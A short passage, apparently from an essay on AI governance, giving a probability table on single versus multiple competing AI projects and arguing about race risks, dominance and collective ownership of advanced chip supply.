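| One project | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Five moderately hostile projects, several survive | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Five moderately hostile projects, one dominates | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Five very hostile projects, several survive | 40% | 95% | 38% |

Having several projects is better here only if they aren't too hostile and none comes to dominate the rest. If one does, people have accepted the dangers of a race and still end up with a single group in charge.

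The chokepoint result requires a single seller, but that seller could have many owners. If every adult held an equal share in the world's supply of advanced chips, and one body negotiated for all of them, nobody could undercut anybody else and everyone would benefit from the leverage. The owners would need to be able to dismiss that body if it began to serve itself. They could probably do so while it still needed their work and taxes, but dismissing it might become much harder once AIs could supply both.
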